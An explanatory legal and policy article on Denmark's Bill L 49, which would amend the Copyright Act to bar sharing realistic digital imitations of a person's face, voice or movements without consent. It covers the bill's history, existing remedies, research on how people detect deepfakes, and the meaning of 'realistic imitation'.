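# Denmark's Bill L 49 on AI replicas of people's faces, voices and movements

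## What the bill proposes and how it reached parliament

Bill L 49 would amend Denmark's Copyright Act to ban sharing realistic digital imitations of another person's appearance, voice or movements with the public without that person's consent. Culture Minister Zenia Stampe introduced it in the Folketing, Denmark's parliament, on 8 October 2026 and hopes it can take effect on 1 January 2027. Most people would call these imitations deepfakes, meaning realistic images, video or sound, made or altered digitally, that show a real person doing or saying something they did not. The bill's own term, "realistic digitally generated imitation", is somewhat narrower, since under the ministry's 2025 draft it excludes imitations that nobody would mistake for the real person.

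The proposal has gone through three versions: a draft that the Ministry of Culture sent out for consultation in July 2025, a revised draft that Denmark notified to the European Commission, and the bill that Stampe tabled. In the July 2025 draft, Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om ændring af lov om ophavsret*, the ministry proposed two protections. A new section 73a, the general protection, would cover every natural person, meaning any human being but not a company or an association. AEPO-ARTIS's *Danish proposal on digitally generated imitations* (2025), an unofficial English translation, expressly includes foreign nationals. A new section 65a, the performers' protection, would give musicians, actors and other performers a further right against imitations of their performances.

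Both protections belong to civil law, so sharing a forbidden imitation would not lead to a fine or prison sentence under them. The person imitated could claim compensation in a civil case, and anyone could report the imitation to the platform that hosts it. Section 76 of the Copyright Act, which sets penalties, refers among other things to "sections 72-75", a range that would automatically have included the new section 73a. The ministry's July 2025 draft therefore replaces the range with a list (72, 73, 74 and 75) to keep 73a out. Sharing a deepfake can still be a crime under the Criminal Code, independently of the bill.

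### The legal ideas involved

Copyright gives the author of a work, such as a novel or a song, the exclusive right to copy it and make it available to the public, including by posting it online. A face is not a work, so copyright has never given much protection to the person in a picture. Section 70 of the Danish Copyright Act gives the exclusive right in a portrait photograph to the photographer. Whoever commissioned the portrait can veto its use, but that person may not be the sitter.

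Besides copyright proper, the act grants neighbouring rights, which protect things other than an author's work, such as a recording or a performance. Under section 65, nobody may record a performer's rendering of a literary or artistic work, or make it available to the public, without the performer's consent. An author can object when somebody publishes the work in altered form, but a singer has no such claim against a sound-alike, as the notes to a 2002 amendment of the act confirm. A computer can generate a track in a singer's voice that contains none of the singer's recordings, and section 65 then does not apply. The bill's protection for performers would cover such tracks.

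A personality right protects a person's dignity, privacy, name, image or voice. According to *Copyrighting Voice and Image* (2026), a post on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog, such rights over voice and image are traditionally non-transferable, mainly defensive and only partly commercial. Their holder can use them to stop somebody from using the voice or image, but cannot ordinarily sell them as an author sells a copyright. The general protection covers exactly what personality rights cover, but the bill would place it in the Copyright Act among the neighbouring rights, and legal scholars dispute that placement.

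The bill also relies on the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which sets how online platforms must handle reports of illegal content. Content counts as illegal under the DSA if either EU law or national law makes it so, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) explained. The DSA has no list of its own. Under the "notice and action" procedure in Article 16, anyone may report an item with a precise and sufficiently substantiated explanation of why it is illegal, and the platform must then decide what to do. The bill's practical value lies mostly in making this procedure easier to use. Once a Danish statute forbids sharing a realistic imitation without consent, a person who reports one can cite a specific provision, and the platform has a comparatively simple rule to apply.

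Because the new rules would affect online services, Denmark had to notify the European Commission and the other member states before adopting them. Member states submit such drafts through a database called the Technical Regulation Information System (TRIS). A notification normally starts a three-month standstill, during which the state may not adopt the draft and the Commission and the other states may comment on it.

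A bill formally enters the Folketing only when a minister or member tables it. The political agreements and public consultations that come earlier often settle its contents, but they are not part of the parliamentary procedure. At the first reading, the parties debate the bill in principle. It then goes to a committee, whose members put written questions to the minister and may propose amendments. The Folketing votes on amendments at the second reading and on the whole bill at the third. A bill that passes becomes law if it receives royal assent within thirty days. A bill that has not completed this process by the end of the parliamentary year, or before a general election, lapses, and a minister or member must table it again.

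### From announcement to draft

The Danish government made its plan public on 24 April 2025, when the then culture minister, Jakob Engel-Schmidt, announced talks with the other parties on an amendment that would make it illegal to distribute manipulated content such as deepfakes, according to Mondaq's *The Danish Copyright Act*. Engel-Schmidt belonged to the Moderates, one of three parties in government. Artisten's *We must legislate on the right to own voice and body* quoted his aim of giving everyone "the right to their own body, voice and facial features", and reported that the government would submit a bill in 2025, the first of several planned dates that it missed.

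Nine parties reached an agreement on 26 June 2025. Kulturministeriet's *Værn mod deling af digitale efterligninger af personlige kendetegn* (2025), the Ministry of Culture's two-page text of the agreement, lists the governing Social Democrats, Venstre and Moderates, along with the Denmark Democrats, the Socialist People's Party, the Conservatives, the Red-Green Alliance, the Social Liberals (Radikale Venstre) and the Alternative. It does not list Liberal Alliance or the Danish People's Party, which also held seats at the time. The nine parties range from the Red-Green Alliance on the left to the Denmark Democrats on the right, so the plan evidently did not divide the Folketing between left and right as usual.

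The agreement already contains the two protections, and much of it sets limits. People who spread an imitation would face neither fines nor prison, and compensation would depend on the ordinary Danish rules on damages. A platform could be fined for failing in its duties under the DSA, for example by not reacting to a report. Stones Law's *Denmark political parties agree to protect Danes against deepfakes* notes that these fines would come from the European Commission or from DSA-tilsynet, the Danish supervisor, which is part of the Competition and Consumer Authority. The parties also accepted that the rules would apply only in Denmark, so an imitation that a platform removed for Danish users might stay visible from other countries. They made the plan conditional on EU law and the European Convention on Human Rights, and they wanted satire to remain as free as before.

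They also decided that the ministry would send out a draft before the summer holidays, notify it to the Commission, and then introduce a bill in the winter of 2025-26.

The consultation ran from 7 July to 21 August 2025, and the draft was due to take effect on 31 March 2026. Bech-Bruun's *DK proposal to ban digital imitations of personal physical characteristics* (2025), a note by a Danish law firm, recorded that nobody had tabled a bill as of 25 September, although its introduction appeared imminent. The bill was introduced a year later.

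### Two missed starting dates

The EU procedure caused part of the delay. Denmark notified a revised draft through TRIS under the number 2025/0654/DK, and the Commission sent comments on 3 February 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Culture closes consultation on bill amending Copyright Act* places the comments under Article 5(2) of the directive behind TRIS, which means that Denmark had to take them into account as far as possible but that they did not block the draft. If the ministry waited for the Commission before tabling the bill, as agreed, it had eight weeks left for three readings, committee work and royal assent before 31 March, which would have been very fast for a contested change to the Copyright Act.

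The ministry had moved the date by then. *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026), a note from the European Commission's IP Helpdesk, reported that the notified draft was to take effect on 1 July 2026. On 26 March 2026, Verfassungsblog still expected the new right to enter into force five days later. The IP Helpdesk's note, dated 1 June, described the text as still a draft one month before it was due to take effect. It did not take effect on either date.

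The evidence suggests that no earlier version of the bill reached the Folketing and lapsed, although two planned dates, in March and July, fell through. The Folketing filed the July 2025 draft in the Culture Committee's general section, "Alm. del", where committees keep papers that do not belong to any bill. Folketinget's *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del* shows that a question to the minister in the session that opened in October 2025 went into the same section. In that question, the committee referred to the text as a draft and asked for a reply to Bernt Hugenholtz, a professor who had argued that Denmark was choosing an unsuitable legal framework. The European Parliamentary Research Service still called the text a "draft law" in January 2026, and the IP Helpdesk called it a "draft act" in June. These two sources are weaker evidence than the committee's files because they are not records of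 parliamentary business, but all the evidence is consistent with the text staying in the ministry until the autumn of 2026.

Denmark held a general election in 2026, before the bill was tabled. The election affects the bill's politics more than its content. The nine parties made their agreement in the previous parliament, so their seats have to be counted again in the new one. The ministry also has a new minister, Stampe, whose party, the Social Liberals, joined the 2025 agreement from outside the government.

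### The tabling and the state of the bill

Stampe tabled the bill on Thursday 8 October 2026, two days after the new parliamentary year began. B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026), a report from the Danish news agency Ritzau, says the minister hopes the law will take effect at New Year. It also says a central aim is for social media and other platforms to remove illegal imitations quickly. Computerworld's *Regeringen slår hårdt ned på deepfakes* (2026) confirmed the tabling that day, based on the ministry's press release.

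The new bill keeps the main elements of the 2025 plan. According to B.T., it protects all citizens and gives artists' performances additional protection. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) traced the bill to the agreement of June 2025 and described an exception for satire, parody and political or social criticism, which does not cover misinformation that poses serious dangers to others. The July 2025 draft had a similar exception.

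The tabling of Bill L 49 is the last step with a confirmed date. On that day the proposal was "still subject to parliamentary approval", according to The News International's *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (2026). The dates of the first reading and final vote are unconfirmed, as are any committee amendments. Since 2025, people have often treated the proposal as law, writing that Denmark has already given its citizens copyright in their own faces. A Verfassungsblog post of March 2026 came close to this claim when it described Denmark as the first EU country to protect image and voice specifically, although the Folketing had not yet voted on the proposal.

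For the bill to take effect on 1 January 2027, the Folketing must complete its work within twelve weeks of the tabling. Danish bills do pass that quickly when a majority supports them. But this proposal has already missed two starting dates, so the new one is best treated as the minister's hope until the third reading is over.

### What a victim could already do

Several Danish rules already applied to deepfakes before the bill. The ministry reviewed the existing rules at some length in the notes to the July 2025 draft, which Folketinget published with the draft.

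The oldest protection comes from two unwritten principles that Danish courts recognise. The first is that nobody may use a person's picture commercially without that person's permission. The ministry cites a 1965 Supreme Court judgment on the actor Buster Larsen for this principle. The second allows well-known people compensation for injury to their feelings and dignity when the publication of a picture unlawfully violates them. The ministry cites a 2010 Supreme Court judgment on the television host Andrea Elisabeth Rudolph for that one. Lawyers largely mean these principles when they speak of the right to one's own image in Denmark.

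The Marketing Practices Act requires traders to observe good marketing practice, and using somebody's picture in marketing without prior permission breaches that duty. A court can prohibit the practice, and the Consumer Ombudsman can issue orders. A trader who disregards a prohibition or an order risks a fine or up to four months in prison. A separate rule bans depicting people in radio and television advertising without their permission. None of these rules apply when the person who posts the imitation has no commercial purpose, as is the case with many deepfakes.

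Under data protection law, an imitation of a voice or face can be personal data if the person can in practice be identified from it. Processing personal data requires consent or another ground in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, and breaches can lead to a fine or up to six months in prison. However, the rules do not apply where they would conflict with freedom of expression and information, so a victim may first have to argue about how to weigh the competing interests.

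Then there is the Criminal Code, which has four provisions of interest:

- Section 264 d punishes the unauthorised sharing of pictures or information about somebody's private affairs, with a fine or up to six months in prison, and up to three years in aggravated cases.
- Section 264 e, on identity abuse, punishes the sharing of material that uses a person's name, picture or other details to manipulate, in an improper way, how that person appears. The penalty is a fine or up to six months. For sexual material, making it is already enough.
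- Section 267 punishes defamation with a fine or up to one year, and section 268 raises the limit to two years for serious false accusations and for some that spread through the mass media.
- Section 279, on fraud, can apply when somebody abuses an identity for unlawful gain.

Section 264 e is the existing provision closest to the bill. The lawmakers' notes to it mention deepfakes and give the example of a victim's face edited into a video so that the victim seems to say something they never said. A court that convicts someone under the section can also order the material deleted. Since existing law already covers some deepfakes, Engel-Schmidt's complaint in Artisten that "technology has overtaken our laws" is too strong.

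The ministry sees a narrower gap, which is clearest in its comparison of section 73a with section 264 e. Under section 264 e, identity abuse is a crime only if the manipulation is improper and the offender acts with intent. Section 73a would drop both conditions, so sharing a realistic imitation without consent would be unlawful even if it was done by accident or through carelessness. The general protection would also cover non-commercial sharing, which the Marketing Practices Act does not. The ministry presents it as a supplement to all these rules and to the unwritten principles.

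Suppose a stranger posts a lifelike video in which a schoolteacher recommends a political party she has never supported. The stranger sells nothing, so neither marketing law nor the principle from the Buster Larsen case would help the teacher. She is not well known, so the Rudolph judgment is less relevant. Recommending a lawful party is hardly dishonourable, so a charge of defamation would probably fail. Section 264 e might apply if she can show that the manipulation was improper and intentional. She would usually have to bring that case herself, because identity abuse is privately prosecuted, although the authorities can take it over in some cases if she asks them to. Data protection law might also help her, subject to the stranger's freedom of expression. Under section 73a, by contrast, she would need to show that the video is realistic, that it imitates her, and that she did not consent.

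She would still have to pursue the matter on her own, as the ministry concedes. If she wanted money, she would have to go to a civil court, where the bill changes less than its publicity suggests. It does more to change how she reports the video to the platform. A moderator who receives a complaint of identity abuse has to guess at a stranger's intent and at what a Danish court would find improper, while a complaint under section 73a depends mostly on the video and the word of the person in it. In their June 2025 agreement, the parties named such reports as the main use of the new rules. The European Parliamentary Research Service likewise said the Danish approach seeks to give people a stronger legal basis for reporting harmful deepfakes.

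## The harm the bill is meant to prevent

The politicians behind the bill tend to defend it by citing several harms at once. When the nine parties reached their agreement in June 2025, DKNyt quoted Lars Christian Lilleholt, Venstre's group leader in the Folketing, as saying that deepfakes harm people who lose control of their identity, and also democracy as a whole, because people can no longer trust what they see. In the agreement, Kulturministeriet added that it expected deepfakes to hit musicians and actors hard, now that almost anyone can copy a voice or a face.

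Each of these harms can occur without the others. If every viewer knows that the video of the schoolteacher recommending a party she has never supported is fake, it deceives nobody, but she may still find it humiliating. If viewers believe it and she never hears of it, it misleads them without humiliating her. If enough videos like it circulate, people may start to doubt genuine footage of others. And if she sang for a living, she might lose paid work to a copy of her voice. A rule that requires her consent addresses the harm to her much better than the other harms, because only she, and not her audience, can object.

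### Injury to the person imitated

The best-known Danish case is Marie Watson, a video game streamer. In 2021 an unknown Instagram account sent her a holiday photo from her own profile, digitally altered to remove her clothes. She told the Associated Press that she burst into tears, in a report The Denver Gazette published as *Denmark eyes new law to protect citizens from AI deepfakes*. When she later looked into how people make such pictures, a simple web search led her to tools that anyone could use.

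Watson gave this account under her own name, and there is no obvious reason to doubt it. It is evidence of how much such a picture can hurt, even when the victim knows it is fake, but not of how often this happens. Watson had heard of other influencers with the same experience, and a question to the justice minister that Folketinget published refers to reports by DR, the public broadcaster, on fake nude pictures among Danish gamers. The 2025 agreement gives no count of victims.

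The bill would also probably not cover Watson's case, because it concerns sharing with the public and the picture was sent to Watson alone. Section 73a would apply if the sender had posted the picture openly. But section 264 e of the Criminal Code can already apply to making such a picture. In Justitsministeriet's *Endeligt svar på spørgsmål 945* (2024), the justice minister told a parliamentary committee that several provisions of the code could apply to deepfakes, depending on the circumstances. Watson had no way to find out who had sent the picture, and the bill does not provide one.

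### Deception of the audience

When Stampe presented the bill in October 2026, she cited Karsten Hønge, a member of parliament for the Socialist People's Party, as her example of political misuse. According to B.T., she said that hundreds of false posts about Greenland had misused him. The posts circulated in January 2025, while Donald Trump was pressing for American control of the island, and claimed that Hønge wanted Russian help to keep it Danish. The Danish fact-checking outlet TjekDet rated the claim not credible on 14 January, according to a database entry in CIMPLE Explorer (2025). The minister seems to be the only source for the figure of "hundreds".

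The posts included a doctored image of a Facebook post, supposedly by Hønge. The English version quoted in *No, Danish MP didn't seek Kremlin's help* (Jones, 2025) has Hønge proposing to "ask for help from Russia to solve this problem". None of the published accounts mentions an artificial version of Hønge's face, voice or movements, which section 73a would protect. A forged text under a politician's name looks more like a matter for section 264 e, which covers the misuse of names as well as pictures.

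In April 2025 the Danish Defence Intelligence Service (FE) blamed Russia for the fake. It traced the fake to an influencer who had promoted Russian positions on Ukraine, and the French agency Viginum identified that influencer as part of a network working for the Russian state. FE thought the campaign's main aim was to create a rift between Europe and the United States. Jones wrote that the campaign also aimed to sway Greenland's March 2025 election, but an AFP report in the Kyiv Post said FE considered this less likely. AFP's version is more believable because "less likely" is a fixed step on the probability scale that FE uses in its assessments. FE published no estimate of how many people the posts convinced.

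So the leading Danish example of political deception was not a deepfake in the bill's sense. The government can still argue that deepfakes will deceive people, and the experimental evidence is fairly strong, at least on whether people can tell real from fake.

Nightingale and Farid (2022), in *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, asked 315 people to tell real faces from computer-made ones. The participants were right 48 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing. A second group of 219 people, who received training and feedback after every answer, were right only 59 per cent of the time. In *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (2024), Diel and colleagues pooled 56 papers with about 86,000 participants. Average accuracy was about 56 per cent across all media and 57 per cent for video, and the overall result did not differ reliably from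 guessing.

Later work does not suggest that people have become better at spotting fakes. Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, tested 664 people. Those with ordinary face-recognition skills spotted only 31 per cent of the artificial faces, which is worse than guessing, because they tended to take the fakes for real. People with exceptional skills spotted 41 per cent. Five minutes of training on typical rendering errors raised these figures to 51 and 64 per cent, but such training will help only as long as artificial faces contain those errors.

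*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), by Barrington, Cooper and Farid, found that listeners took a clone and a genuine recording for the same person about 80 per cent of the time, and recognised an artificial voice as artificial only about 60 per cent of the time. A 2024 report by Hove and colleagues, which Folketinget has on file, found that Danes did not do much better than chance at telling AI images from real ones. The report also noted a shortage of systematic research on Denmark.

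In all these tests, people were asked to look for fakes. Someone scrolling through a feed is not looking for them, which should make fakes harder to spot, but has other clues, such as who posted the video and whether any newspaper has reported on it.

People can also fail to spot a fake without coming to believe something false and important. Barari, Lucas and Munger tested belief directly in *Political Deepfakes are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media*, a 2020 experiment published in its final form in 2025. They showed more than 5,000 Americans invented scandals about a politician, some as deepfake video and others as audio or text. Nearly half of those who saw the video believed the scandal had happened, as did about the same share of those given audio or text. If that still holds, a law against realistic imitations removes one way of spreading a lie but leaves cheaper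 ones, such as text, which was evidently enough for the people who forged Hønge's post. Video generators are far better in 2026 than they were in 2020, though, so video may now convince more people than text does.

In *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025) classified election images from X, Bluesky and Reddit and counted 5.86 per cent as deepfakes. Most were benign, and the harmful ones drew very little attention. Lepper (2026), in *Almost one in three voters saw ‘deepfake’ AI content of candidates*, reported a more alarming result from a British poll of over 2,000 people by the think tank Demos. In that poll, 30 per cent said they had seen a deepfake or other AI-made content about a politician before the May 2026 local elections. The poll depends on people recognising AI content, which the experiments show they do badly, so some will have missed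 fakes and others will have counted genuine clips.

### Doubt about genuine recordings

The government's most ambitious claim is about trust. In the 2025 agreement, the parties warned that manipulated pictures can make people fundamentally doubt what is real, and that this could "at worst" become a democratic problem. Engel-Schmidt put it more strongly, telling reporters that deepfakes of politicians "will undermine our democracy" if the politicians cannot have them taken down.

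In Folketinget's *Spørgsmål 29* (2025), dated 14 October 2025, a member of the Culture Committee asked the minister whether the government had documented specific cases in which deepfakes had threatened democracy in Denmark. The question drew on criticism from Justitia, a Danish think tank on the rule of law. The parliamentary record lists the question as unanswered, and the agreement does not name such a case.

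The government's own study, Digitaliseringsministeriet's *AI-kloner og falske valgplakater* (2025), found only five political deepfakes in the weeks before the 2024 European Parliament election. Two consultancies monitored Facebook, X, YouTube and TikTok from 5 May to 9 June 2024. They searched the pages of 2,198 politicians and 484 media outlets, among other places, for words such as "fake" and "deepfake", which produced 3,517 posts, videos and comments. Danish parties had made two of the five deepfakes and published them openly, including one of the prime minister, Mette Frederiksen. The other three showed foreign politicians. The researchers also found 14 "cheapfakes", which are pictures altered with simple tools, for instance by changing the slogan on an election poster. Most of these looked like satire or mockery.

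This method finds only fakes that some user has called fake, so it would miss a deepfake that fooled everybody. The ministry acknowledged that the study could not give a full picture. Still, the study found no covert deepfakes of Danish politicians in five weeks of searching before a national vote.

The same study contains better evidence for the worry about trust. Users accused news media of spreading fake news or deepfakes in 69 cases and politicians in at least 20. One user accused Villy Søvndal, a candidate, of using a deepfake in a campaign video from the Arctic, but the video was genuine. The ministry warned that sarcastic accusations are hard to tell from sincere ones, and many of the users were probably being rude. It concluded that a single political deepfake seems to have little effect, but that many of them might wear down trust over time.

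Experiments support this to some extent. *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (Vaccari and Chadwick, 2020) showed 2,005 people in Britain versions of a well-known deepfake in which Barack Obama insults Donald Trump. Only about one in six believed that Obama had said it. About a third were unsure, and those people had less trust in news on social media. Barari and his colleagues showed people a mix of real and fake clips. They found that party loyalty had little effect on how well people spotted deepfakes but a large effect on whether they accepted real videos, since people tended to reject genuine footage that embarrassed their own side.

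A politician might exploit this by dismissing a true recording as fake, an advantage that researchers call the liar's dividend. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested it with over 15,000 American adults in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024). Politicians who falsely called a scandal misinformation won back some support when participants had read about the scandal, but not when they had seen it on video. The participants answered in the early 2020s, when people had better reason to trust video than they have now, so the video result may be out of date.

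The Danish intelligence services have been more restrained than the ministers. Before Greenland's election, FE and the security service PET noted in FE's *Vurdering af truslen for påvirkningsvirksomhed fra fremmede stater* (2025) that AI could speed up disinformation. They also described fake profiles posing as Danish and Greenlandic politicians, but saw no link between them and foreign states. A year later, FE judged in *Truslen fra påvirkningsaktiviteter mod folketingsvalget 2026* that Denmark was very likely a priority target for Russian influence. That assessment discusses disinformation, cyberattacks and hackers, but does not mention deepfakes.

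### Performers' income

The leading example among performers is David Bateson, a voice actor known from the video game series "Hitman" and Lego's English-language advertisements. Thousands of users shared AI clones of his voice. The Danish Rights Alliance, which defends creative industries online, reported this to the platforms. Its director, Maria Fredenslund, told the Associated Press that the platforms asked which regulation the alliance was referring to, and the alliance could not name an exact one.

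The story gives no figure for Bateson's lost earnings, and the parties wrote only that performers "must be expected" to suffer. A client with a free clone has less reason to hire the actor, but clips that fans share for fun may cost the actor very little. The case is weak evidence of lost income, but it is the strongest Danish case for the remedy, because a named person's voice was copied, the platforms received a report, and the report failed because there was no rule to cite, which the bill would provide.

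### Which harms a consent rule reaches

A consent rule does not cover invented people, because nobody exists to give or refuse consent. *Falske læger på YouTube står bag 100.000 vildledende videoer* (Rasmussen, August 2026) describes more than 1,000 YouTube channels run in the names of doctors who do not exist. The Spanish fact-checkers at Maldita found the channels, which had about 100,000 videos in 30 languages. One of these doctors, the Danish-speaking "Sofie Larsen", gives older men advice on enlarged prostates. Viewers who trust her may be harmed, even though she is not a replica of a real person. Legitimate Danish firms have also advertised with AI-made people and made-up customer stories. Juul (2026), in *Ulovligt på flere niveauer*, showed three such cases to the Danish consumer council. The council considered all three misleading, which makes them a matter for marketing law.

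The bill also does not cover genuine photographs used in a false setting, because an unaltered photograph is not a digitally generated imitation. Bjørnager (2026), in *Mystisk og ubehageligt*, found years-old pictures of Danish women on fake profiles on foreign dating sites. The women never agreed to this, and their injury resembles Watson's.

A Danish claim for compensation is worth little if the poster is anonymous or abroad and the victim cannot identify or sue them, but a platform can still remove the material. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, traced many of the pages behind fake stories about British politicians to profiles that appeared to be based in Vietnam. Meta removed some of the most prolific accounts after the investigation, without needing to find the people behind them. *Utallige falske historier om kongehuset deles på flere facebooksider* (Bjørnager, 2026)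 describes false stories about the Danish royal family that had spread to many Facebook pages after an earlier wave with AI images. The bill relies on the same kind of pressure on platforms, so it could help with some of this material. Section 73a would cover a realistic fake picture of the king but not an invented story about him, and the page could stay up and publish more stories.

Even when an imitation is plainly unlawful, others can watch and copy it before the person imitated has discovered it, reported it and waited for the platform to act. Watson told the Associated Press that once such a picture is online "you're done". Removal also does not undo the imitation's effect on people who have already seen it. In three experiments, reported in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), Clark and Lewandowsky showed several hundred people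 a fake video confession to a crime or other wrongdoing. Many still relied on the confession when judging the person, even when they had been warned that the video was fake and believed the warning.

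## What counts as a realistic imitation of a person

Section 73a(1) sets out the general protection in one sentence. In the July 2025 draft that Folketinget published, it covers realistic digitally generated imitations of a natural person's personal, physical characteristics ("virkelighedsnære digitalt genererede efterligninger af en fysisk persons personlige, fysiske kendetegn"). Nobody may make these available to the public without the consent of the person imitated ("må ikke tilgængeliggøres for almenheden uden den efterlignede persons samtykke"). The version that Denmark notified to the European Commission, titled *Draft act amending the Copyright Act* in English, has the same sentence.

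Neither draft defines these words in the provision itself. The ministry explains them in the notes to the draft, and Danish courts give such notes considerable weight. The ministry revised the notes between July 2025 and the notification. The bill tabled in October 2026 has its own notes, which would prevail over the earlier ones. How far they differ is unconfirmed.

### Realism as a risk of confusion

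The ministry considers an imitation realistic if it is apt to create a risk of confusion ("forvekslingsrisiko") with an actual depiction of the person. This is narrower than the everyday meaning, which requires only a good likeness. The schoolteacher in the fake party video would therefore have to show both that the figure looks or sounds like her and that the video could pass for a genuine recording.

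This is why portraits fall outside the rule. A digitally generated drawing or painting may be an excellent likeness, but the ministry assumes that nobody would mistake it for reality. The English version of the notified draft calls such a portrait "realistic", which seems to contradict the rule, but the Danish word in the July 2025 draft, "vellignende", only means that the portrait looks like the sitter. The rule presumably still covers an image that could pass for a photograph, even if it is called a portrait.

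Fantasy figures also normally fall outside the rule, because they create no risk of confusion. The ministry treats this as a question of degree. An imitation with discreet fangs or elf ears may still create that risk, but an alien with the person's features normally does not, and neither does an otherwise lifelike figure with neon green skin and pink eyes. The rule also does not cover an imitation in a context that explicitly appears as a recognisable fantasy world, so a perfectly lifelike minister riding a dragon over a city of elves falls outside it. This exclusion no longer applies if someone crops the video to the minister's face and posts that.

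It is less clear whose confusion counts. Trade mark law also has a confusion test, based on the average consumer of the goods concerned, but the notes to section 73a name no such person. The wording "apt to create" suggests that the teacher need not prove that anyone was actually fooled. The ministry says it worries that the public will lose its ability to judge whether a statement is genuine. *Deepfakes*, a guest post on the intellectual property law blog The IPKat, also connects the test to the public's ability to distinguish digital content from reality.

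If an AI-generated video imitates a schoolteacher, strangers may take it for real footage of somebody, but only people who know her, such as her pupils and their parents, can take it for footage of her. Section 73a protects everyone, famous or not, so confusion among people who know the person has to be enough. The ministry does not say this explicitly, but it follows from the provision's purpose.

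Whether an imitation counts as realistic also depends on how closely the imagined viewer is looking. Diel and colleagues found that ordinary viewers do little better than guessing at spotting fakes, so almost any competent deepfake will qualify if the standard is an ordinary viewer, but few will if it is a forensic expert. In its notes on the satire exception, the ministry observes that people often watch social media videos without sound, or hear the sound without seeing the picture. It seems to have a fairly distracted viewer in mind, which is the sensible choice for a rule about social media.

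In the consultation, the Rights Alliance, which reports fakes to platforms, asked for clearer tests, probably because moderators have to apply the test quickly and without hearing witnesses. The notified draft adds an explanation that "realistic" means closely resembling reality in its expression, which is little more than a paraphrase of the word.

### Editing with and without AI

The bill's phrase "digitally generated" covers "everything generated using technological means", which the ministry takes to include both AI and simpler editing tools. If somebody uses an ordinary photo program to cut the teacher's face out of one picture and paste it into another, the result can infringe section 73a, just as a video generator's output can. In the notes on performers, which use the same phrase, the ministry calls realism the decisive factor.

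In this respect the bill is wider than the EU's AI Act, whose deepfake rules concern content that an AI system has generated or manipulated. But the bill is narrower in subject matter, because the AI Act's definition also includes objects, places and events. The Act could therefore cover a fake picture of a parliament building on fire, while Section 73a would cover it only if it also showed a recognisable person.

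This definition of "digitally generated" is broad enough to cover every photograph taken with a phone, since each is generated using technological means. A genuine photograph falls outside the rule because it is not an imitation of the person it shows. The rule's scope therefore depends heavily on the word "imitation", which the ministry does not define beyond requiring that the imitation be of a natural person.

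Altered photographs are harder to classify. According to B.T., somebody turned a picture of Stampe into a video without her consent. The movements in such a video are invented even if the picture was real, so the provision would cover it if it could pass for genuine footage. Read literally, the provision might also cover a portrait in which an editor has only corrected the colours and removed a spot from the chin. The result is digital, lifelike and recognisable, and the notes set no minimum amount of alteration.

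A portrait retouched to remove a spot is probably still a picture of the person rather than an imitation. The ministry wants to prevent material that makes people appear to send messages they never sent, or that shows them in situations far removed from their normal lives, and removing a spot does neither. It is harder to defend the same conclusion for a photograph altered to make a politician look twenty years older or visibly drunk, because it shows a condition the politician was never in. The notes don't say where between these cases an edited picture becomes an imitation, so a court would have to decide.

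### Voices and movements without a face

The ministry defines personal physical characteristics as traits that distinguish a person and are unique to that person. These include, but are not limited to, appearance, voice and movements. Together these traits make a person recognisable, but the bill also protects each one separately if imitating it alone could cause confusion. The ministry gives the example of "certain characteristic voices", so a sound clip without any picture can infringe section 73a.

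The bill probably protects ordinary voices too, because the ministry mentions characteristic voices as an example, not a condition, and the general protection covers everybody. A clone of an ordinary voice can evidently be close enough to count as a realistic imitation, as Barrington, Cooper and Farid's listening tests showed.

Recognition is the harder problem, because an unremarkable voice with no name attached may not remind listeners of anyone in particular. If the clip opens with the teacher's name and school, they will know at once whose voice it is supposed to be. The ministry requires the imitated trait to cause confusion "in itself", which could mean that the name does not count. But the ministry also counts a fantasy-world setting against the person imitated, and it would be odd if context could never count in that person's favour. A name should probably be allowed to help a good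 clone qualify as a realistic imitation, though it cannot make up for a poor one.

The notes give no example of a realistic imitation of someone's movements. Some people have a recognisable walk or way of gesturing, and software can transfer recorded movements to another body, but few viewers will think they are watching the original person if that body has somebody else's face. In most cases, imitated movements will only make an imitation of a face more convincing. They are more likely to matter on their own when the face is hidden, for instance in a video of a masked figure or of someone filmed from behind.

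Section 73a covers only physical characteristics, so it would not apply to an invented text in the teacher's writing style, even if the text completely fooled her friends.

### Cases at the edges

Suppose someone clones an actor's voice and uses it for a cartoon bear. The bear is a fantasy being in a fantasy world, which weighs against protection. But real actors often voice cartoon animals, so a listener has good reason to think that this actor did too. The ministry does not say which consideration prevails. However, it excludes fantasy figures because they do not cause confusion, and a drawn bear does not make the voice less believable. The actor should therefore have a claim under section 73a, or under the performers' protection if the clone imitates a performance.

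The July 2025 notes on performers exclude live concerts by look-alike and sound-alike bands because their imitations are not "digitally generated". Section 73a uses the same words, so a human impressionist should remain free to perform and to post a recording of the act, since the camera does not generate the imitation. The exclusion no longer applies if the impressionist uses software to replace the voice in the recording with the celebrity's. The ministry also does not intend to restrict legitimate cover recordings. It reasons that a small number of cover artists have little effect on what musicians earn, while digital copies of a singer's voice compete directly with that singer's own music.

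A video game character modelled on an actor will usually raise no problem, because studios generally scan actors under a contract that includes consent. Without consent, whether the rule applies depends on the game. According to the bill's notes, an actor's face on an elf in an enchanted forest is outside the rule. The notes do not settle the case of a lifelike character in an ordinary modern city, which is not obviously a fantasy world. Players may not be confused, because they know it is a game, but people who later see a short clip online could be.

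The most awkward case is an accidental double. Suppose an advertising agency generates a face for an invented nurse, and it happens to look exactly like a real nurse in Aalborg. Her colleagues assume she posed for the advertisement, so people certainly confuse the generated face with hers. The ministry states that section 73a applies to accidental and careless sharing, but that statement concerns the act of sharing and does not settle whether a coincidental likeness can be an imitation.

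In ordinary language, a coincidental likeness is not an imitation, because to imitate somebody is to copy them. Copyright law similarly holds that a person who independently creates the same work as somebody else has not copied it. But requiring the nurse to prove copying would let any deliberate imitator claim coincidence, since she cannot see the agency's prompt or the pictures its AI model was trained on. A rule could exclude true coincidences but treat a very close likeness as evidence of copying, which the agency would then have to explain. The notes contain no such rule.

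### Whether a label removes protection

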